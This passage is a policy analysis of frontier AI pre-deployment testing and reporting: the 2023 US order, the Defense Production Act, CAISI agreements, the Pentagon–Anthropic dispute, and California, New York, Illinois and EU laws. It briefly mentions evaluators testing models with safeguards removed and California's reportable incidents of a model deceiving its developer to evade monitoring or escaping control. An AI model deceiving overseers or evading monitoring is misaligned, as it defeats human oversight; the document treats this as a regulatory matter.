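Testing windows seem to have stayed short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists published testing times that miclchen collected with an AI model and spot-checked, so the figures warrant some caution. According to this list, AISI's successor CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and one week with Opus 4.6 early in 2026. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted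 would have taken too long to develop. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

### Reports and voluntary sharing compared

The table compares the reporting requirement in the 2023 order with the two voluntary channels. Its entries on the testing agreements come only from NIST's public descriptions, so the agreements may cover more than the table shows.

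| | Mandatory reports, 2023 order | White House commitments, 2023 | AISI and CAISI agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies | Developers above the 10^26 threshold (10^23 for mainly biological data) and owners of large clusters | 16 signatories by July 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026 |
| Training plans | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
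| Weight security | Companies describe their protections | Companies promise protection, but no report to government | Not mentioned |
| Cluster locations | Yes, with total computing power | No | Not mentioned |
| Red-team results | Results of relevant tests that the company has run | Public summary, minus details too dangerous to publish | Government runs its own tests |
| Direct access to the model | No | No promise to government | Yes |
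| Timing | Ongoing, with no deadline before release; one known survey | Red-teaming for major releases; no fixed date for the public report | Before and after release |
| Could a company withdraw? | No; wilful refusal was a crime | Yes | Yes |

The sceptics' best case is the row on red-team results. By the end of 2024, AISI had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous biology and cyber skills, so a BIS form asking those two companies about the same models would have produced much familiar material. BIS proposed its quarterly rule only eleven days after AISI announced the agreements. The Defense Production Act bars officials from collecting data that another agency already holds in adequate form, so the companies might eventually have used AISI's tests to contest some of the questions.

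Even where AISI tested a model, the overlap was incomplete. A large developer can test a model for months and has access to versions that outsiders never see, while AISI had one version for a short period. If a company's biologists had found a worrying ability after weeks of work, a truthful report could have alerted officials to something AISI's testers would have missed.

In direct testing, officials choose the questions and watch the answers, so they don't have to rely on the developer's choice of tests. AISI could also compare rival companies' models by giving them the same test. That comparison would be hard to make from separate reports by companies that had each designed their own tests. For the o1 tests, cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of what the models had done. They could judge whether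 a failed attack had come close to succeeding, which they couldn't have done from a company's one-line summary.

If BIS had asked Anthropic in October 2024 for its red-team results on the upgraded Sonnet, Anthropic might have honestly reported that it had tested the safeguards and fixed the weaknesses it found. The report would have included the UK institute's old attack only if Anthropic had tried it on the new model. A good test by outsiders probably reveals more about a particular model's behaviour than a report of the developer's own tests.

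Officials who test a model learn much less about the company that built it than about the model itself. Testers cannot learn from a model's answers where its weights are stored, how many employees can copy them, or whether the company plans a much larger training run. The argument that the reports repeated what companies already shared is weakest on these subjects.

Commerce treated the two kinds of information as separate work. The department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* lists the mandatory notifications under one heading and AISI's tests under another. The two offices were in the same department and could have compared their information, but the statement does not describe them doing so.

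### What continued without the mandate

When Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, he created something like a natural experiment, because observers can compare what happened before and after. If companies had been sharing information with the government only because the law required it, they might have stopped.

AISI continued testing under a new name, CAISI, with a new emphasis on standards and innovation. MeriTalk reported that CAISI renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

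By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models not yet released. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers could measure what a model could do without jailbreaking it first. Specialists from other agencies took part, and the new agreements allowed testing in classified environments. None of this had been part of the reporting requirement.

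This is good evidence for the sceptics' view that companies will share a lot with the government without a legal duty. It may even suggest that companies are franker when the relationship is cooperative. A company answering a mandatory survey will want its lawyers to check every answer, because a careless sentence could become evidence against it. The same company may be more relaxed about letting government engineers experiment with a model and discussing the results with them.

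But the figure of 40 is little help in judging coverage, because NIST did not break it down by company, by date, or into tests before and after release. For more than fifteen months after the revocation, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had no announced testing agreement with CAISI. NIST called the later agreements "expanded" collaborations, so some informal work may have come first. It did not mention Meta or Amazon, both early signatories of the White House commitments.

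Companies can also stop sharing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, describes a case from September 2026 in which Anthropic did not give the UK institute its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, although it gave access to similar organisations in the United States. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests. Anthropic had not explained its decision when ITPro published the story, and may have had a good reason. According to the Financial Times, British officials worried that the decision reflected a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before.

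American officials lost nothing in that episode, and by then the US government had its own voluntary scheme for access to models before release. But the UK institute had no guarantee of access to Anthropic's next model, even though it had been testing the company's models since 2024 and was one of the most experienced evaluators in the world.

### Late and missing safety reports

Public safety reports became less dependable in 2025. The best-documented case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched in late March. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025) that the model still had no safety report and that critics saw this as a breach of Google's promises to the US government. Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch.

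The card was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its account of the safety evaluations "meager", according to Fortune. Google denied that it had gone back on its commitments and said it would publish a detailed technical report once the final version was generally available. A longer report appeared in late June.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published a model card only in August.

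OpenAI's explanation points to a weakness in the 2023 commitments. They applied to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier, but nobody had the job of deciding what "current" meant. If it meant July 2023, GPT-4.1 was probably covered. If it meant the date of each release, a company could skip the report for any model that did not beat every rival.

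Officials may have tested a model or received a private briefing even if no public report exists. A published report can also leave out what government testers found. For example, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the tests by AISI and the UK institute but does not include their results. Judging what the government knew therefore requires looking at its access to each model.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the evidence points to a gap in what Google shared with governments before launch, at least in Britain. After British lawmakers complained about the delayed report, Google told Fortune (2025) that its models underwent rigorous safety checks, including by the UK institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But Google has said that it gave the institute the model only after the March launch. There was also no announced agreement giving CAISI's predecessor access. At launch, American officials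 may therefore have known little more than the public about Google's tests, unless Google briefed them privately.

The unfinished BIS rule probably would not have closed this gap in time. If Google had reported the finished model on the quarterly date of 15 April, its answers about test results would have been due on 15 May at the earliest, a month after the public model card appeared. Under the rule, officials could have learned about Google's training plans and security much sooner, provided the model crossed the computing threshold.

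When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, it already had an agreement covering "major new models". It is not public whether OpenAI counted GPT-4.1 as one or whether the government tested it. A mandate based on computing power would have removed the argument over the word "frontier", but it is unclear whether it would have covered GPT-4.1, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation the model used.

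Grok 4 is the best example in favor of a mandate. xAI had not signed the 2023 White House commitments and had no announced testing agreement with the US government at the time. If the training run exceeded 10^26 operations, as seems likely, xAI would have had to report whether or not it wanted to. Officials would at least have had the right to ask what tests xAI had run and how it protected the weights.

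At least some public reporting later improved. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, the day Google launched the model. Public criticism may have helped, but so may ordinary improvements in how Google prepared its releases.

### Why continued sharing does not settle the question

Voluntary testing survived without mandatory reports after January 2025, but this does not show that the reports had been useless.

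Trump revoked the order when the reporting mandate had barely started. Ending the mandate may have changed very little, even if a fully implemented version would have mattered, so the effect of the revocation is a poor test of the mandate's value.

Other pressures remained. The Defense Production Act was still law, so a later administration could have sent another survey. Companies wanted government contracts and good relations with officials. Some faced new reporting duties in Europe and in American states. A company might also have cooperated with CAISI hoping to avoid stricter federal rules. No similar group of American developers was free of these pressures, so nobody can say how much each pressure contributed.

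The mandate may also have helped create the voluntary system. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements while it was in force and they already had to disclose test results to the Commerce Department. Letting another part of the department test their models may therefore have seemed a smaller step. NIST presented the agreements as building on both the 2023 order and the voluntary commitments. The agreements survived the order's revocation, which shows that the companies had other reasons to keep them, but the companies might not have signed them without the order.

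Most importantly, no agency has published figures on how many training plans, cluster locations or descriptions of weight security companies volunteered after January 2025. CAISI has disclosed how many evaluations it completed, but that number doesn't show whether companies kept sharing this other information. They may have continued to provide all of it in private meetings, or none of it.

Suppose a company gives CAISI a model for a week of tests in March and begins training a much larger one in April. Even if CAISI's evaluation is excellent, officials might not learn about the larger model until the company chooses to tell them. A mandatory report of the company's plans could give them months to recruit testers or warn the company about its security. If the company had already told officials about its plans informally, the report would add little beyond an official record.

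The Commerce Department holds the survey answers and AISI's test results from 2024. Officials could compare them with each other and with their notes from company meetings to see which facts came only from the mandatory reports, but no such comparison is public.

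## Whether the Defense Production Act set a usable legal precedent

Defenders also value the reports as a legal precedent. They argue that because the government used the Defense Production Act to question AI companies, and the companies answered, a later administration could more easily do it again. That depends on how sound the legal argument was, how much of the precedent survives the order's revocation, and what later officials want from AI companies. In February 2026, the Defense Department reportedly threatened to use the same Act to make Anthropic give up limits on how the military could use its model.

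### The government's reading of the statute

A president cannot impose a new duty on private companies just by signing an order. *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the power has to come from the Constitution or from Congress. Biden relied on two clauses of section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

The general clause sets a low bar because it covers information "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act, so a useful report can qualify even if it isn't indispensable. The clause on studies of the defence industry is probably the firmer basis for mandatory reporting, because Congress wrote it with industry surveys in mind.

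Both clauses depend on what "national defense" means, and the Act defines it broadly. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

In its Federal Register notice, BIS tied even the safety questions to defence supply. Test results would help officials judge whether a weapons maker could build on a model, since an unreliable one might cause a fatal accident. If a model had dangerous abilities, officials would need to know how industry should prepare to defend against them.

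The argument about dangerous abilities covers most of what people usually mean by AI safety, but it is also the least direct. Testing whether a chatbot can help a novice make a biological weapon provides little evidence about whether the same model can steer an aircraft. The connection is still real, because a country that expects a new kind of attack needs industry to produce defences against it.

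### The objection that safety is not production

The most detailed critique is *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a Mercatus Center policy brief. Ashley Mehra, then a student at Yale Law School, argues that the Act is for securing the supply of tangible goods. Truman used it to prioritise defence contracts during the Korean War, and Trump used it to get ventilators made during the pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and Biden's order required information rather than more of any product.

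Mehra accepts that Biden "plausibly derived" his authority from section 705 of the Defense Production Act and that the section's wording is broad. But she argues that the President's discretion extends only to administering the Act, so any information he collects has to serve defence supply. She suspects that Biden was instead gathering information for future regulation.

There is some evidence for her suspicion. Buchanan said the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before the public got them, which is a regulator's aim, and he did not mention supply. But her complaint about knowledge is weak, because a power to study the industrial base includes acquiring knowledge. Some of the purposes she criticises, such as labelling AI content and preventing bias, come from the order's opening statements, whereas Section 4.2(a) itself referred to the availability of safe and reliable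 AI, including for national defence and critical infrastructure.

Mehra thinks that if a company had sued, it could have used several Supreme Court and appeals court decisions. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, which shows that judges do not simply accept a president's view of his own powers. Under the "major questions doctrine", courts hesitate to read vague statutory language as granting a power of vast economic or political significance. She also cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, which concerned an order by President Clinton, for the rule that an order needs a clear connection to the purpose of the statute it relies on.

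The major questions doctrine is a serious obstacle for presidents, but it fits the reporting requirement less well than it fit Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of those tariffs. BIS estimated that its quarterly rule would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, which is not a vast burden, and Mehra had no dollar figures of her own. She could point to the political importance of AI, but Congress had expressly given the President the power to demand reports.

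Her proposed alternative narrows the dispute further, because she thinks the President could lawfully use the Act on AI if he aimed at specific foreign threats and tied his measures to concrete defence needs. She argues that courts would probably defer to Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. She would even let him require developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter hostile uses of AI. In this respect her version would compel more than Biden's order, which never required a company to run a test.

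### Speech, trade secrets and the role of Congress

A company could also have argued that the reporting requirement violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The argument would have been strongest against questions that call for an opinion, such as whether a model is dangerous. But most of the required information was factual and went to the government in confidence. Courts generally treat demands for facts, which tax collection and accident investigations depend on, more leniently than demands to express a particular view.

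Trade secrets posed a more practical problem. The Act's confidentiality rules restrict disclosure but leave officials free to use what they learn. Arnold & Porter's *Expansive Reporting Requirements on AI Technologies*, another law firm's note, predicted that the reports would inform new export controls, which BIS administers. A company might therefore have worried less about a leak than about giving BIS facts it could use to write a rule that would lose the company foreign customers. A cautious company would have worded its reports carefully, even though there is no point in the government asking questions if it cannot act on the answers.

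The objection that Congress had not decided the matter is partly right. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and Mehra counted more than 120 AI bills, of which only a handful became law. Republican critics, including Representative Obernolte, who challenged Raimondo over the requirement in 2024, could fairly say that Congress had never voted for federal oversight of frontier models. But Congress had written section 705 and, according to Morrison Foerster, had reauthorised the Act 53 times by late 2023. The lack of an AI law seems a better reason to stop a president from telling companies how to build their models than to stop him from asking about them.

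Other critics objected more broadly to how presidents have used the Act. Arnold & Porter list clean energy, pandemic supplies and cyberespionage among its recent uses and cite John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who called Biden's AI order a "concerning expansion". Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Act as a general-purpose tool that administrations of both parties use to subsidise favoured industries. This long record of loose use made the AI reporting requirement look less unusual but did not make it lawful, since presidents can repeat a doubtful practice for years if nobody sues.

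Industry complained mostly about the burden of reporting. Esube Bekele, who oversees AI investments at In-Q-Tel, an investment fund for the US intelligence agencies, said that small startups feared the requirement, according to The Washington Times (2024). Their fear was misplaced for the time being, because BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried about informal pressure. He compared the threat of regulation to a sword hanging in the room, which can change people's behaviour without ever falling. A written demand under section 705 is less open to this criticism than a private telephone call, because the statute limits what officials may ask and a company can contest the demand in court.

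### What a revoked order can leave behind

A precedent can be a court ruling, an administrative routine or an example that later politicians can cite. The 2023 order established these three kinds of precedent to very different degrees.

No court appears to have ruled on the reporting requirement. Mehra still treated judicial review as hypothetical in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order, and Rozenshtein mentioned no ruling when he discussed the requirement a year later. For a court to rule, a company would have had to sue or refuse to answer, and there is no public sign that any did. Companies had little reason to if sharing test results took only a day of an employee's time, as some chief executives told Buchanan, since a lawsuit would have cost far more and annoyed the government.

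So the requirement left no judicial precedent for either side. If BIS sent a similar survey tomorrow, a company could still raise every objection described above, even if it had answered the survey in 2024.

The order left a little more behind in administrative practice. BIS has a questionnaire that it has used once, a draft rule and a published legal argument, so a later administration could restart reporting much faster than Biden's started it. BIS may not need a new executive order, because its authority to collect information under the Act came from an earlier order, 13603, and revoking the 2023 order did not remove that authority.

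A proposed rule is not legally binding. Judges sometimes treat a long and consistent practice as evidence of what a statute means, but one survey and an unfinished rule do not amount to such a practice. The next president also abandoned the practice, which weakens the precedent further.

The order was more successful as a political example. A president demanded information from the most powerful AI companies, they supplied it, and the industry kept operating. Legislators elsewhere later copied the 10^26 threshold. But opponents of such requirements can point out that Trump ended this one on his first day in office with no obvious political damage to himself.

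### The threat against Anthropic

The Act returned to the AI debate in February 2026, in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude models rather than over reporting. The Pentagon had originally accepted restrictions on that use in its contract with Anthropic. In January, according to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement.

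Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to back down. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would otherwise cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to force it to tailor its model to the military's needs. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) also reported both threats, citing people familiar with the matter.

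The threat probably concerned Title I of the Act, which lets the President put government orders first and direct the supply of goods and services. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, inferred this from the press reports, and it fits Axios's description of a power to make companies accept and prioritise contracts. He called the move from Section 705, which is in Title VII, to Title I "an enormous escalation".

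The table compares the demands that officials might make. The assessments of Title I follow Rozenshtein's analysis.

| Demand on an AI company | Power in the Act | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about training, security and tests | Title VII, section 705 | Broad wording, used on AI companies in 2024, no known ruling |
| Serve the government before other customers | Title I, priorities | Well established, including for software |
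| Supply the same model without contractual limits on its use | Title I, priorities or allocation | Contested |
| Retrain the model to remove its safeguards | Title I, compelled contracts | Weaker, because the result looks like a new product |

Answering a section 705 survey does not change a company's model or policies, but under Title I the company might have to supply something it had decided not to sell.

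Much of the legal argument depends on whether Claude without the contractual limits is the same product. The government could argue that it is, because the model's weights would not change. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it offers no one an unrestricted version. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government, because it lets the President attach whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate. However, presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War, so there is little precedent for interpreting it.

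Forced retraining would be harder to defend. The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one magistrate judge in New York refused to allow. The FBI relied on a much vaguer statute than the Defense Production Act, so the Pentagon's position would be stronger. But Anthropic could argue that its training decisions are expression, and that the government would be compelling it to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects such decisions.

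There is no sign that the Pentagon invoked the Act. Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A lawyer told Defense One (2026) that this designation depends on a separate statute, section 3252 of Title 10, which deals with risks such as sabotage and back doors in computer systems. The threat to invoke the Act, like the reporting requirement, therefore produced no court ruling on how far the Act applies to AI.

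### Who can use the precedent

Rozenshtein argues that Biden's use of the Act made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the statute doesn't cover AI at all. Anthropic could still have contested the specifics of this demand, because Biden's use of the Act did not make every demand on an AI company lawful.

BIS's reasoning makes the problem worse. To justify collecting safety information under a supply statute, BIS had to argue that frontier models were becoming essential to the defence industry. Its Federal Register notice stated that the government must be ready to take actions to ensure that these models "are available to the defense industrial base". BIS wrote this to explain why it needed reports, but a Pentagon lawyer could use the same sentence to argue that Anthropic must hand over Claude.

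Anyone who defends safety reports under the Defense Production Act has to argue that frontier models are a defence resource, and the stronger that argument is, the stronger the case for commandeering a model.

The reporting requirement probably did little to cause the threat. Hegseth would very likely have threatened to use the Act even if Biden had never signed an AI order, because Title I had been law since 1950 and the Pentagon had a strong motive. "We need them and we need them now," a defence official told Axios, referring to Anthropic, whose model was then the only one in use for the military's most sensitive work.

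Whether the threat was bad for safety depends partly on who should set the limits. Hegseth held that no company may dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, and one can reasonably argue that elected governments should decide how their armies fight. But a senior official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model "without any safeguards". Using the Act that way would have removed protections without putting a public rule in their place. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should write the rules for military AI, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also took the dispute as evidence that the country needs AI laws.

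The threat could also make future reports less candid. If BIS asks a company whether its new model is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and the company truthfully says yes, officials can prepare defences, but the Pentagon also learns which model to demand. After February 2026, a company's lawyers would have reason to consider both uses of the answer.

A president might try to use Title I to delay a dangerous release, arguing that a power to allocate services includes a power to withhold them. This seems unlikely to work. Under the Act, the President cannot use Title I to control general distribution in the civilian market without first finding that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and a model about to go on general sale is not obviously scarce.

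Officials may not need to win such arguments. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, has observed that simply having a power available can give officials enough leverage to get a result. Here the Defense Production Act supplies the threat that Thierer compared to a hanging sword. An official could use it to press a company to postpone a risky release or, as happened in February 2026, to drop its restrictions.

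### Whether the power still exists

Section 705, like most of the Act, expires on a date set in section 717(a) unless Congress extends it. That date was 30 September 2025, but by February 2026 Congress had moved it to September 2026, according to Rozenshtein. He does not say when Congress passed the extension, so the power may have lapsed briefly in the autumn of 2025.

Congress has since extended the Act again, by only ten weeks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moves the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* also lists the Act among the laws the bill would extend. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). BIS could therefore still have sent AI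 companies a mandatory survey in October 2026.

The Anthropic dispute may have made a longer renewal harder. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned Hegseth would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the Act if he turned it against American companies. Republican Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio proposed narrowing Title I. His *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have deleted "or appropriate" from the main power to compel, restricting it to what is necessary for defence. It would also have limited controls on the civilian market to declared emergencies, normally for no more than a year.

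Davidson offered his text for the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of that bill in July 2026, but the Senate had not taken it up by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). In June, Trump invoked the Act's provisions on voluntary agreements between companies to help increase munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The administration's continued use of the Act makes another extension likely. If Congress instead lets section 705 lapse, a president who wants to repeat the 2024 survey will need a different statute.

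## State and EU laws that attach penalties to reporting

The 2024 survey rested on a defence-supply law that Congress now extends by weeks or months at a time. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written laws specifically for AI developers, with reporting deadlines and larger fines for missing them. The EU's law also lets officials restrict a model. Most of the new duties are less than a year old or have not started, so the laws' text is more informative than their results.

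### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note, calls it the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. The act applies to any "frontier developer", which its text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large" and have extra duties.

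A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it decides whether to release a model. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades control.

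By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The 2023 requirement had no such deadline.

California lets developers choose which tests to run. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they only have to say "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. If a company promises that outside biologists will test every major model, then skips the tests to meet a launch date, the state can sue. Under the 2023 order, the same company would have had no results to report. Letting companies write these promises themselves weakens the law, because a cautious lawyer will probably advise a company to promise less. Companies can also change their promises, as long as they publish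 the change and a justification within 30 days.

Some information goes only to the state. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The 2023 requirement covered models still in development, but companies did not have to report how they were using them internally.

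All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
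- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53's list of reportable incidents is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the law would not obviously require the developer to tell the state. The same is probably true if a model broke into another company's computers and did $20 million of damage, unless the model had also deceived its developer. Only the item on deception clearly provides early warning, because it can apply before anyone suffers harm.

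The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The fine applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### Faster reports in New York and audits in Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the original RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they had themselves determined to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the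 legislature.

Lawmakers then replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with language from California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). They removed the ban on risky releases. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

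New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a fifth of the time California allows. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, whichever comes first. After three days a company can often say what happened but not why, and the law lets it amend the report later. But New York also copied California's narrow list of incidents, so the state will receive faster reports about the same few types of incident.

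The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for some of what BIS wanted, such as training plans, without a new statute.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Developers report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's 72-hour reporting deadline matches New York's. The fines are also the same as New York's.

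Illinois added an outside audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for an American law. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or receiving payment that depends on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of what it published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

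An annual check by outsiders improves on BIS's quarterly rule. An auditor with access to internal records might discover that a company had skipped a test it claimed to have run. But the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements, including the company's own framework, rather than the safety of its models, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

### Why no state official can halt a model

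None of the three state laws lets an official stop a training run or a release. A developer could publish an accurate report saying its new model could help an amateur make a weapon and that it has decided to accept the risk. If its framework allows that decision, the developer has complied with the reporting law. If its framework forbids the decision, the attorney general can sue for a fine, but the law does not provide for blocking the release.

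A $1 million fine under the state laws is a hundred times the $10,000 fine in the Defense Production Act, although the state laws don't carry the Act's threat of prison. It is still less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. Managers may worry more about a public lawsuit accusing their company of breaking its own safety promises than about the fine.

From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois also prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contact people, and neither law gives officials an express power to reject it because a model is dangerous. A company that ignores the rule faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest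 company covered. If a court did order an unregistered company to stop, the company could presumably resume once it had filed the statement and paid its share of the costs.

California may send incident reports to the federal government, and the other two states can share theirs with federal agencies. A report might therefore reach a federal official with more expertise or more influence over the company, but no state official is required to forward it.

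### What the EU can do after a report

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, including American ones. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers have longer to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

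The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the American threshold, so the EU's rules can cover models that fall outside all three state laws. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. BIS proposed similar notices, but on a quarterly schedule.

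Developers of these models must evaluate them, including through red-team tests, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

The Act requires incident reports without undue delay. The deadlines come from a code of practice that companies can sign to demonstrate compliance. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. As published in July 2025, the code requires a first report within two days if a company's model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of a model's weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured, a case that California's list leaves out.

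The Commission can demand documents and further information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that officials can evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

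Of the reporting regimes described here, only the EU AI Act lets officials act against the model itself in response to a report. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The power applies only to the European market, so it would not stop a training run in Texas, and a company could keep using the model internally or release it elsewhere. But few large developers would readily give up the European market, so an official who can close it has more leverage when asking a company to wait.

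### The Commission's first four months

By early December 2026, the Commission was known to have used these powers only to request information. It sent its first requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday.

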